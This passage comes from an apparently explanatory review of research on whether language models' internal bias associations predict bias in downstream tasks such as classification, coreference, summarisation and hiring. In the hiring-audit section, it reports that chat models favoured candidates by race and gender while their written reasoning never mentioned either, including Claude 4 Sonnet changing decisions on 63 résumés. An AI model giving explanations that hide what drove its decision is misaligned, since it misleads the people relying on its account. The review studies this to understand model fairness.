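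CEAT normally measures how close a group is to pleasant and unpleasant words, which isn't the same as toxicity. To match the task tests better, a modified version replaced those lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from a toxicity dataset. Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and the ninth stayed at 0.41. The biggest change was for gender and the toxicity of written text, from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlation for gender and toxicity detection only went from −0.12 to 0.04. Matching the words helped in general, but it didn't make CEAT a dependable predictor.

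Matching the groups and the data made less difference. StereoSet and BOLD cover different racial groups, and restricting both to roughly the same four changed the correlation with regard scores from −0.08 to 0.19 and the correlation with stereotypes from −0.18 to 0.08. Having the models continue sentences from StereoSet instead of Wikipedia changed the correlation with stereotypes from −0.18 to 0.02. All of these correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

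The task scores also depended on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five sentence openings 100 times each. When they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of continuations with negative sentiment rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. They used the same settings for every model in the main comparison, but other settings might have given different correlations.

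### Comparisons of masked models

In the classification tasks, Cao and colleagues measured associations before fine-tuning and task gaps after it, so fine-tuning could have weakened the relationship. Cabello and colleagues avoided this problem by computing both scores from the same weights. They tested thirteen masked language models on sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", which people from different social groups had already completed. The task gap was the difference between how well a model predicted the words men gave and the words women gave. It therefore concerns a model's users rather than the people described in a text.

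Cabello and colleagues reported only whether each correlation was positive or negative, but their published scores are enough to calculate its size. One performance measure is how often the model's top guess matches the person's word. The other also gives partial credit for matches with lower guesses, such as 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third.

| Association test | Gap in top guesses | Gap with partial credit |
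|---|---|---|
| Log probability score | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT, word alone | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| WEAT, word in a sentence | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Five of the six correlations are weak or close to zero, but the sixth, 0.61, is fairly strong and exceeds the 0.55 needed for significance with thirteen models. It may still be due to chance, because if the six correlations were independent, at least one would pass the 5 per cent test by chance about a quarter of the time. The results are also sensitive to individual models. Leaving out albert-base-v2, whose log probability score of −7.02 is far from all the others, raises the correlation in that row from 0.09 to 0.33. Showing that two quantities are independent is as hard with data like these as showing that they are related.

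*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) had an even smaller sample, with five masked models. Delobelle and colleagues compared them on several association tests and three task measures: the true positive rate gap on Bias in Bios, the gap on WinoBias Type 1 sentences, and a measure of how far the WinoBias results favour one gender. They found "no tangible evidence" that association scores were related to task scores in general. Individual correlations with Bias in Bios, however, ranged from about −0.80 to 0.47, and they single out the strong correlation for a version of WEAT that uses the word's own vector in a sentence.

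Delobelle and colleagues expected negative correlations because a higher score on Bias in Bios means more bias. But a higher WEAT effect size normally means more bias too. If so, a negative correlation means that models with stronger associations had smaller gaps on Bias in Bios. With five independent models, even a correlation of −0.80 falls short of the 0.88 in magnitude needed for significance. The researchers cautiously advised using association tests that avoid word vectors, adding the WEAT version that did correlate, and testing the downstream task as well.

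### Did the tests measure the same bias?

One objection to these results is that the tests compared measure different things. A model may link maths with men without linking mechanics with men, so there is no reason to expect a WEAT score for school subjects to predict errors about occupations. Sivakumar and colleagues likewise attribute the conflicting findings in earlier work partly to the use of different measures for associations and for tasks.

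Katô and Miyao tested this objection in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They repeated the English experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but took the words for the association test from the task data. They used 45 sets of vectors for each comparison, more than twice as many as in the original. For WinoBias, they measured how close its stereotypically male and female jobs were to "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose the words from those that were unusually common in hateful or harmless tweets, or in tweets aimed at men or women.

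| Comparison | Spearman correlation with WEAT |
|---|---|
| WinoBias, matched words | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| WinoBias, standard WEAT words | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech and gender, matched words | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech and race, matched words | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The first two rows differ sharply for both word2vec and fastText. Even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found for word2vec disappeared when Katô and Miyao used the standard words. On this evidence, much of the earlier failure to find correlations for coreference came from measuring the wrong associations.

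Katô and Miyao's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better measurement, because they changed the word lists they used to raise and lower the bias as well as those they used to measure it. For the matched comparison, they altered the links between the WinoBias jobs and the pronouns, then measured those links with both tests. For the standard comparison, they altered links with words such as "salary" and "algebra". The experiment also produced vectors that differed mainly in the bias under study, whereas models from different developers differ in many other ways that could affect their task gaps. A correlation of 0.9 under these conditions is probably close to the best an association test could achieve.

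Using matched words also did little to strengthen the correlation for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, not only on whether it contains a hateful word. WinoBias, by contrast, requires the system to connect a pronoun with a job, which is almost exactly the link that WEAT measures.

The hate speech results still show some pattern. A system that links African American English with hatefulness will wrongly flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers its precision for them, and catch more of the hateful ones, which raises its recall. Katô and Miyao therefore predicted opposite signs for the correlations with precision and recall gaps, and the reverse pattern for gender. With matched words, all eight correlations had the predicted sign, although only one was significant and the eight are not independent. A combined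 measure such as F1 can miss a real effect because the changes in precision and recall partly cancel.

### How noise hides a correlation

Even when two tests measure the same bias, random error in either one weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the association score × reliability of the task score)

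Reliability is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects real differences, as opposed to the luck of which test items the researcher happened to use. A reliability of 1 means no noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the association test has a reliability of 0.5 and the task test has a reliability of 0.7. Then:

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35

That is below the 0.46 needed for significance with 19 models, so a fairly strong relationship would usually go undetected. The table gives approximate percentages for the sample sizes in these studies, under the same assumptions and with every model counted as an independent data point.

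| Study | Data points | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | 5 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Cao and colleagues, written text | 12 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Cabello and colleagues | 13 | 0.55 | 20% |
| Cao and colleagues, classification | 19 | 0.46 | 30% |
| Katô and Miyao | 45 | 0.29 | 70% |

An 80 per cent chance would require about 60 models. The real chances are probably lower than the table suggests, because the data points are not independent. Cao and colleagues' 19 models come from only about six families, and four of them are different sizes of GPT-2. Katô and Miyao's 45 sets of vectors are variants of a few original sets.

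The reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 are assumptions, but they are not pessimistic. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* measured the reliability of ten task tests on ten frontier models. Guey and colleagues split each test's items in half, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and adjusted the result for the length of the full test. Reliability was 0.57 for WinoBias, 0.56 for a hiring test, and 0.04 for a test of workplace opinions. Several other tests had no usable signal. If a task test has a reliability of 0.57, its expected correlation with even a perfect association test is at most √0.57, or about 0.75.

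Reliability also depends on which models the researcher compares. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, the reliability of one test, in which models describe imaginary people, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. The test hadn't changed, but the models now differed more from one another. A weak correlation among similar models therefore doesn't rule out a stronger one in a more varied group.

### What "no correlation found" can mean

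A correlation of zero across 19 models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.45 to 0.45. If the reliabilities of the two scores are 0.5 and 0.7, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.77 and 0.77. Cabello and colleagues used even fewer models, and thirteen are too few to support their claim that association and performance are independent in practice.

A correlation near zero can have causes other than noise, and the coefficient alone can't distinguish between them. The English hate speech data contained two real trends in opposite directions. The standard WEAT lists measured different associations from the ones that mattered for WinoBias. In Spanish, the sets of vectors may have been too similar for any relationship to show. In some tasks there may be no relationship, because the system bases its decisions on other evidence.

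These distinctions matter less to someone who only wants to choose a model, because if the association test is noisy, the noisy score is all they have. With an observed correlation of 0.35, association scores explain about 13 per cent of the variation in task gaps, so they are a poor basis for choosing between two models even if the underlying relationship is strong. The four studies give good reason not to rank models for a task by their scores on a standard association test, though they don't establish that associations have no effect on decisions.

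### Newer models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. It notes that the early studies focused on static vectors and tasks such as coreference, which differ greatly from the automated decisions developers now assign to language models. But comparisons on newer models are rare, and most differ in design from the early studies.

The closest study is Hosseinpour's master's thesis from April 2026, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*. It scored seven BERT-like models before and after fine-tuning them for toxicity detection. After fine-tuning, one CEAT score correlated with the difference between how often the models flagged harmless comments mentioning men and how often they flagged those mentioning women. All the correlations Hosseinpour reports are between scores from that stage, so a developer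 would have to fine-tune the model before measuring its associations. That removes much of the saving in effort that makes association tests attractive.

*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested chat-era models on stereotypes from Nepal. Models' agreement with stereotyped statements correlated weakly, and often negatively, with bias in their sentence completions. Neither measure is a downstream task, so this mainly adds to the evidence that different ways of eliciting a stereotype give inconsistent results. Abdullah X has compared associations with decisions across eight chat models, and Lum and colleagues compared benchmark scores with realistic writing tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues also report correlations, but across occupations rather than across models.

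Guey and colleagues tested the most current set of models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but used no association benchmarks. Their results are still relevant because they show how well task tests predict one another. They used Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how closely eight tests of occupational gender bias agreed in ranking nine of the models. W was 0.07, no better than chance. Agreement remained low when they added the six weaker models, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

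If eight task scores are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with any one association score can't add up to more than 1. An association score that predicted all eight equally well could therefore have a correlation of at most 0.35 with each.

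## Experiments that change the model or its training data

A correlation across different models can't isolate the effect of their associations, but an experiment can come closer. A researcher can take one pre-trained model, make a copy with weaker associations, fine-tune both on the same data and compare their task gaps. If the copy has a smaller gap, the change made before fine-tuning is the likely cause. If the gaps are equal, the task may not depend on those associations, fine-tuning on that data may have restored them, or the method used to weaken them may have only hidden them from the association test.

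### The bias transfer hypothesis

The strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues also describe a weaker form, in which the pre-trained model at least mostly determines the harm the finished system does. If the strong form were true, they expected that changing a model's associations would change its task gaps, and that the associations would explain those gaps better than the fine-tuning data. Both forms are stronger than the claim that some associations sometimes carry over, so evidence against the hypothesis may not rule out that claim.

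They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning RoBERTa for two tasks.

| | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict one of 28 occupations from a biography without pronouns | Decide whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic |
| Association score | Log probability bias score for "she" and "he" with each occupation | How negative the words are with which the model completes sentences about, for example, a gay or Muslim person |
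| Task score | True positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies | False positive rate for harmless comments that mention a group, divided by the overall false positive rate |

They then made four kinds of change:

- They replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, so that the model began fine-tuning without any knowledge of language.
- They added random noise to the model's word vectors.
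- For the biographies, they applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which vectors differ by gender and subtracts them.
- They altered the fine-tuning data, either by balancing "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation or by deleting comments that mention identity terms.

SentDebias replaces each vector h with:

h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here the vⱼ are the gender directions, and ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ measures the component of h along each one. The standard method sets γ to 1, which removes that component completely. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50, where negative values strengthen the gender component.

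The changes to the model shifted the association scores greatly but hardly affected the results on biographies. Starting from random weights lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent, yet its gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model. With SentDebias at γ = 50, the correlation was 0.96. These correlations show that the same occupations had the largest gaps, but they don't measure whether the gaps stayed the same size. The results for surgeons are better evidence on size, because at every level of SentDebias the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon with a "he" biography as one with a "she" biography.

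The comments were a partial exception. Random weights or added noise modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink and in some cases grew.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, object to combining SentDebias with the log probability score. SentDebias doesn't change the model's inner layers and mostly evens out the gendered words, so a test that compares "she" and "he" in a blank will give a low bias score even if "nurse" is as stereotyped as before. However, when they reversed the test and measured the probability of the stereotyped word instead, SentDebias still had the best score of the methods they compared. The objection also doesn't apply to random weights, which contain no associations for the test to miss.

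### Two sources for the same bias

Before any of these changes, Steed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between association scores and task scores across the 28 occupations, and 0.59 across the 50 identity terms. Associations therefore predicted task gaps moderately well, even though altering the associations barely changed the gaps. They attribute the correlation to cultural biases that the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data share.

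To separate the two influences, they fitted a regression, which estimates how the task score varies with one quantity while the others stay fixed:

log(task score) = β₀ + β₁ × association score + β₂ × bias in the fine-tuning data + controls

For biographies, the bias in the fine-tuning data is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she". For comments, it is the share of an identity term's mentions that appear in toxic comments.

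| Task | Difference in the data or the model | Difference in the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | "She" share 10% higher | 6.5% higher |
| Biographies | Association gap 0.3 lower | 0.5% higher |
| Comments | Toxic share 10% higher | 6.3% higher |
| Comments | Negative sentiment 0.1 higher | 3.7% higher |

SentDebias weakened the link between "nurse" and "she" by about 0.3. The accompanying change in the task score was a tiny rise in the ratio, but if bias transferred, a weaker link should lower it. For comments, the association has a clearer effect, although the fine-tuning data still matter more.

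The regression shows only a correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation, the gaps hardly changed, and their correlation with the original gaps was 0.94. The share of women is therefore probably a proxy for something else, such as differences in how women and men in the same occupation describe their work.

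In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tested this idea in a near-replication with BERT. Balancing the pronouns again made no difference. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to "he" or "she", and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text. With pre-trained BERT, the gap shrank for every occupation. In this case, the model's associations helped identify the words that caused the gaps, even though changing the model's weights before fine-tuning had done little to reduce the gaps.

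Steed and colleagues had less success deleting words from the toxic comment data. The original pattern of bias disappeared only when they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term and also started training from random weights. The table gives the correlation, across identity terms, between each version's false positive rates and the original classifier's.

| | Comments with identity terms kept | All of them deleted |
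|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The classifier could apparently learn to link "gay" with toxicity from either the comments or its pre-training on web text. Either source was enough to produce much of the pattern, which disappeared only when both were removed. Removing one source at a time therefore underestimates how much each can contribute alone. The pre-trained associations mattered, especially when the fine-tuning data gave the model nothing else to learn about a group. This is evidence against the conclusion that pre-training plays no part, but it doesn't undermine Steed and colleagues' practical advice that developers concentrate on the fine-tuning data.

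In the pre-trained models, however, a 10 per cent cut in mentions of an identity term was associated with a 7.2 per cent lower false positive rate. Deleting comments may therefore have made false positives less frequent but left the same groups worst affected.

### Training a model not to rely on group terms

An earlier experiment found that bias reduction before fine-tuning can carry over. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also used RoBERTa, but they fine-tuned it twice:

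1. They trained it on a first task, such as hate speech detection, with an extra penalty for bias.
2. They discarded the part of the network that produced the final classification and kept the rest.
3. They trained it on a second dataset with no penalty.

One version of the penalty measures how much the model relies on a group term w. The researcher deletes the term from the text and records the change in the prediction, φ(w). The model then learns to minimise:

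task error + α Σ φ(w)²

Suppose deleting "Muslim" from a comment lowers its hate score from 0.7 to 0.2. Then φ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25α. If the deletion changes the score by only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01α, so the model can reduce its total error by learning to score the comment from its other words. Another version trains a second classifier to predict the sensitive attribute, such as the writer's dialect, from the model's internal vectors, and trains the model to make those predictions fail.

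Jin and colleagues trained hate speech detectors on posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured the detectors' false positive equality difference on template sentences. Lower values are better.

| Final training data | No earlier training task | Earlier task, no penalty | Earlier task, with penalty | Penalty on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
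| Half of the Gab posts, after the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Simply training on an earlier task produced part of the improvement. In the first row, the penalty reduced the score by a further 7.7 points. When the two datasets came from different sites, the penalty contributed less than 2 points, a small amount compared with the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty directly to the final task always worked best.

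The results for other kinds of bias were mixed. A toxicity classifier's accuracy on tweets in African American English, all of which Jin and colleagues treated as harmless, rose from 78.8 to 81.2 per cent. The coreference gap on WinoBias was 8.0 points when the model was not trained on an earlier task. It rose to 10.5 when the model was trained on biographies first, and adding the bias reduction lowered it only to 9.3.

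In the formula z = other evidence + w × a, a is the strength of an association and w is how heavily the decision relies on it. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which aims to reduce a by changing the model's vectors, without training the model to make any decision. Jin and colleagues instead reduced w, using a penalty that trains the model to classify comments without relying on the group term. The model can reuse that skill in a second hate speech task, but the skill may be of little use in a less similar task.

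They also found that the penalty made reliance on group terms less likely to return at the start of the second round of training. Steed and colleagues see no conflict between the two papers. They argue that fine-tuning can overwrite some of the bias from pre-training, so a carefully designed extra round of fine-tuning can help.

### Debiased models after fine-tuning

Removing associations before fine-tuning has generally worked less well. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) made three debiased versions of each of seven masked language models. One method reduced gender differences in the vectors of words that don't refer to gender. Another trained the model further on text with the genders swapped. The third increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

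All three methods lowered the models' scores on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a related sentence test. Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for three tasks. Bias generally fell on a sentence similarity test, which checks whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as more similar to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". It often rose on occupation prediction and on a test of what a model infers from sentences such as "The accountant ate a bagel". For one version of BERT, the first method reduced bias on all three association tests but increased it on all three task tests.

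The reason may be that both the original and the debiased models pick up bias from the task data during fine-tuning. Task bias, measured every 500 training steps, grew in both. Kaneko and colleagues distinguish training sentences that themselves express a stereotype from neutral sentences with biased labels. For example, "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are both neutral, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women.

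They also noticed that bias increased in more models on datasets with a stronger imbalance between male and female words. This is weak evidence because, with only three datasets, the ranking by imbalance had a one in six chance of matching the ranking by number of models by accident. The least imbalanced dataset was also the smallest, with 5,700 examples compared with 251,000 and 392,700, so the models had less opportunity to relearn anything from it.

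Across all 28 models, two of the nine rank correlations between association and task scores were significant when associations were measured before fine-tuning (0.53 and 0.30), and only one was significant when they were measured afterwards (0.38). Measuring associations after fine-tuning therefore didn't generally make them better predictors of task scores, even though both scores then came from the same weights.

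Kaneko and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Jin and colleagues, but they describe the earlier evidence too narrowly, as one model and two datasets about gender stereotypes. Jin and colleagues did use only one model, but they covered six datasets and three kinds of bias, and they reported that the effect only partly survives.

Tokpo and colleagues tested whether debiasing removes gender information. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish female from male words, such as "queen" and "king", by their vectors. They then gave it the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences with no gendered words. If debiasing had removed the stereotypes, the probe would do no better than guessing.

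The probe often did much better. In ALBERT after SentDebias, it matched words to their stereotypical gender almost as accurately as before, but with much lower confidence. SentDebias had made the difference between "nurse" and "engineer" smaller but left it consistent enough for a classifier to learn from. If the vectors for "nurse" and "engineer" differ by only 0.01 along some direction, fine-tuning can compensate by giving that direction a larger weight.

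The association tests also gave conflicting results about which debiasing methods worked. On BERT, Context-debias improved the score on a version of SEAT but worsened the log probability score, while SentDebias did the opposite.

None of the three methods that Tokpo and colleagues tested significantly reduced the true positive rate gap by itself. Removing or swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data did reduce it, and the best result came from swapping genders in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data. SentDebias's one success was that predictions changed significantly less when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a test biography. In classification, SentDebias removes gender from the vector for the whole text, which the classifier uses directly. Its effect may therefore come more from removing information just before the decision than from changing the model's associations.

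In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), a change further from the decision did have an effect. The paper studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model, in which gender information was concentrated in the vectors that represent input words. Altering the bias in those vectors changed the bias downstream. The success of an intervention may therefore depend on finding the part of the network that the later behaviour uses.

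### Working backwards from the task

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, reversed the usual experiment by reducing bias in the fine-tuning data and then measuring what had changed inside the model. They compared CEAT with a measure called compression, which comes from a probe that predicts gender from the model's vectors. Compression is higher when the vectors help the probe encode the correct genders in a shorter message, and higher compression means that gender is easier to extract from the model.

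They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the biographies. In the table, "task bias" is the correlation across occupations between the true positive rate gap and the percentage of women. For the last column, they froze the model and retrained only its final classification layer on the original data.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Task bias | Task bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
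| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies, which had looked like the best method, mainly trained the last layer not to use gender information that was still present in the rest of the model. When Orgad and colleagues retrained that layer, most of the bias came back. They also left RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on top with balanced data, and task bias was just 0.15. A model can therefore keep all of its internal associations and still show much less bias on a task, which is a problem for using association scores to predict task bias.

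Balancing worked here, which seems to contradict Steed and colleagues' finding that it made almost no difference. One likely reason is that Steed and colleagues removed the pronouns from their biographies, while Orgad and colleagues left them in except when testing deletion. If nearly all the nurses in the training data are women, a classifier can learn to treat "she" as evidence for "nurse", and balancing the data removes that association. It has much less effect on what the classifier learns from other words that differ between women's and men's biographies.

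Orgad and colleagues also tested how well each internal measure predicted the task scores across differently trained versions of RoBERTa. They report R², the share of the variation in task scores that a linear fit on the internal measure explains.

| Task and measure of task bias | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Biographies, sum of true positive rate gaps | 0.05 | 0.02 |
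| Biographies, the same after retraining the last layer | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Compression did better than CEAT in all three rows. An R² of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Orgad and colleagues suggest that compression did better partly because they measured it on the task's own data, while CEAT used words and sentences from elsewhere. The same explanation could apply to Katô and Miyao's high correlations for WinoBias with matched words.

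The probe also predicted different things in the two tasks. For coreference, it predicted a job's stereotypical gender from the vector of a word such as "nurse", with the pronoun hidden. This is close to an association test for the same stereotypes that WinoBias measures. For biographies, it predicted the gender of the person described. A model may encode this clearly without treating women and men differently, so it is less surprising that compression predicted the gaps poorly.

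### Facts that the input leaves out

Bias from pre-training is easier to see when the task lets a model add information that isn't in its input. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied models that summarise articles. Given an article about someone called Jung Lee, a model might describe the person as South Korean even though nothing in the article supports this. The researchers traced such errors to links between names and nationalities that the models had learned in pre-training. Modelling choices changed how many unsupported claims appeared in the summaries, but not which nationalities they involved.

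This is a clearer case of bias transfer than anything in the classification experiments. A biography contains many clues to a person's occupation, and fine-tuning trains the classifier to use them. An article that never mentions nationality gives a summariser no evidence of it, so if the model adds one, the name may be its only basis for doing so. Fine-tuning can make the model add fewer facts without changing which nationality it associates with the name Jung Lee.

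### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Developers often use chat models without fine-tuning them for the task, so there may be no task dataset to correct. They can still change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in a matched audit of hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

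The researchers gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the differences in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included details about Meta, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in the three commercial models. In the open model Mistral Small, the difference rose from 2 to 11 points. Differences averaged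 over the four instructions reached 12 points, and differences for some combinations of model, details and instruction reached 15.

The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's description mentioned people "from all backgrounds", so Karvonen and Marks repeated the test on the commercial models without the phrases about diversity. The preferences remained about as strong.

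Other small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before they answered, the racial difference disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models' explanations gave no sign of this difference. In one test, changing the group signal altered Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

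For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks could edit the activations directly. From a separate set of artificial prompts, they computed the average activations for White and Black people and took the difference as a "race direction", u. They found a gender direction in the same way. As a model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 5 for White people and 3 for Black people, b is 4. The edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction and does not change its other components. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every token.

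The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's, where most students are Black, or Emory's, where most are not. The artificial prompts had not used colleges to signal race, so the direction seems to represent more than a list of names.

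The edit removed the difference without making the models' answers useless. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two.

### Information about a group and stereotypes about it

These results are good evidence that the models' internal information about race and gender caused the differences in interview rates, but not that stereotypes did. A model has information about race and gender if it can tell from a résumé that the candidate is probably a Black woman. It has a stereotype if it links Black women with some trait, such as being bad at programming. A model usually needs the information to base a decision on a candidate's group, but that decision may not involve a stereotype.

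Removing names from job applications works in a similar way. If the gap between groups disappears, the employer must have been using the names, but the reason could be a belief about the groups' abilities, dislike of one group or a policy of favouring one. Anonymous applications keep all three from affecting the decision. Likewise, Karvonen and Marks's edit would stop a model from using race whether it had learned a stereotype from web text or a preference for disadvantaged groups from later training.

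The usual stereotypes are an unlikely cause of these preferences, which run in the opposite direction. In the original WEAT results, African American names were further from pleasant words than European American names were, which would suggest fewer interviews for Black candidates. A chat model could have the same association and still favour Black candidates. Its association score would then predict bias in the wrong direction, even though information about race was affecting its decisions.

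Karvonen and Marks note that their method may leave general associations intact, such as the link between nurses and caregiving. To test whether a stereotype causes biased hiring decisions, a researcher would have to weaken the model's link between a group and a trait, check that the model can still recognise the group, and repeat the same hiring decisions.

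## Correlations across occupations and groups within one prompted model

A model's associations are more likely to show up in its answers after prompting than after fine-tuning, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Mackraz and colleagues tested this for gender in 2024. In 2025, Sivakumar and colleagues, largely the same team at Apple, extended the work to other groups and many more prompts. Both studies found correlations of at least 0.94 for gender, calculated across occupations within one model rather than across models.

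### The same sentences in two formats

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave each model the 3,160 WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations, in two formats:

- For the association score, the model simply continued a text, and its next-token probabilities determined which occupation it linked with the pronoun.
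- For the task score, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the pronoun. The options were the two occupations and "Unknown", in random order. In zero-shot prompting the question came alone, and in few-shot prompting it followed worked examples, usually three.

Both scores use the same measure, called selection bias. For an occupation o, it is:

SB(o) = % of times the model chooses o with a male pronoun − % of times it chooses o with a female pronoun

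Suppose a model chooses the carpenter in 80 per cent of the relevant sentences with "he" and 30 per cent of those with "she". The carpenter's score is +50. If it chooses the nurse 25 per cent of the time with "he" and 65 per cent with "she", the nurse's score is −40. The model's average bias ignores the signs, so that opposite leanings don't cancel out:

average bias = Σ |SB(o)| / number of occupations

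For these two occupations it is 45 points.

The correlations between the two formats ranged from 0.94 for Llama 3 70B to 0.98 for Llama 3 8B. Almost every occupation skewed towards the same gender in both formats, usually the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

Each correlation uses 200 points, because the researchers ran the 40 occupations with five random seeds. The points are not independent, because the association score involves no randomness, so an occupation's five points share the same association score and differ only in the multiple-choice answers. With 200 independent points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.94 would run from 0.92 to 0.95. With 40, it runs from 0.89 to 0.97, so the relationship remains strong.

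WinoBias also helps to produce a high correlation because half of its occupations are male-dominated and half are female-dominated. Suppose both formats give the male-dominated jobs scores around +40 and the others scores around −40, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. The correlation would be about 0.94 even if the two formats' scores were unrelated within each half. Real scores probably vary more, since "designer" and "tailor" leaned in different directions on the two types of sentence in Llama 3 8B. A correlation of 0.98 therefore requires some agreement within each half, but much of it comes from the difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

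### Other groups

For groups other than women and men, Sivakumar and colleagues used BBQ questions whose context contains the answer. In one, a well-dressed friend plays loud music at a party and a casually dressed friend does not. The association format ends with "When asked, 'Who is a rude guest?', the answer is", and the model continues from there. Selection bias doesn't fit these questions, so the researchers used another measure in both formats:

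score = times the model picks a group on negative questions / all times it picks that group

A score of 0.5 means no bias. If a model picks the older person 60 times on negative questions and 40 times on the others, the score for older people is 0.6. These are the correlations for Llama 3 8B:

| Category | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
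| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The highest correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Age has only two groups, old and not old, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so apart from variation between seeds, the correlation could only have been 1 or −1. A value of 0.98 therefore shows little more than that the same group fared worse in both formats. The same applies to socioeconomic status if only poorer and richer people were compared. Categories with more groups, such as nationality and religion, provide a harder test, and their correlations are lower.

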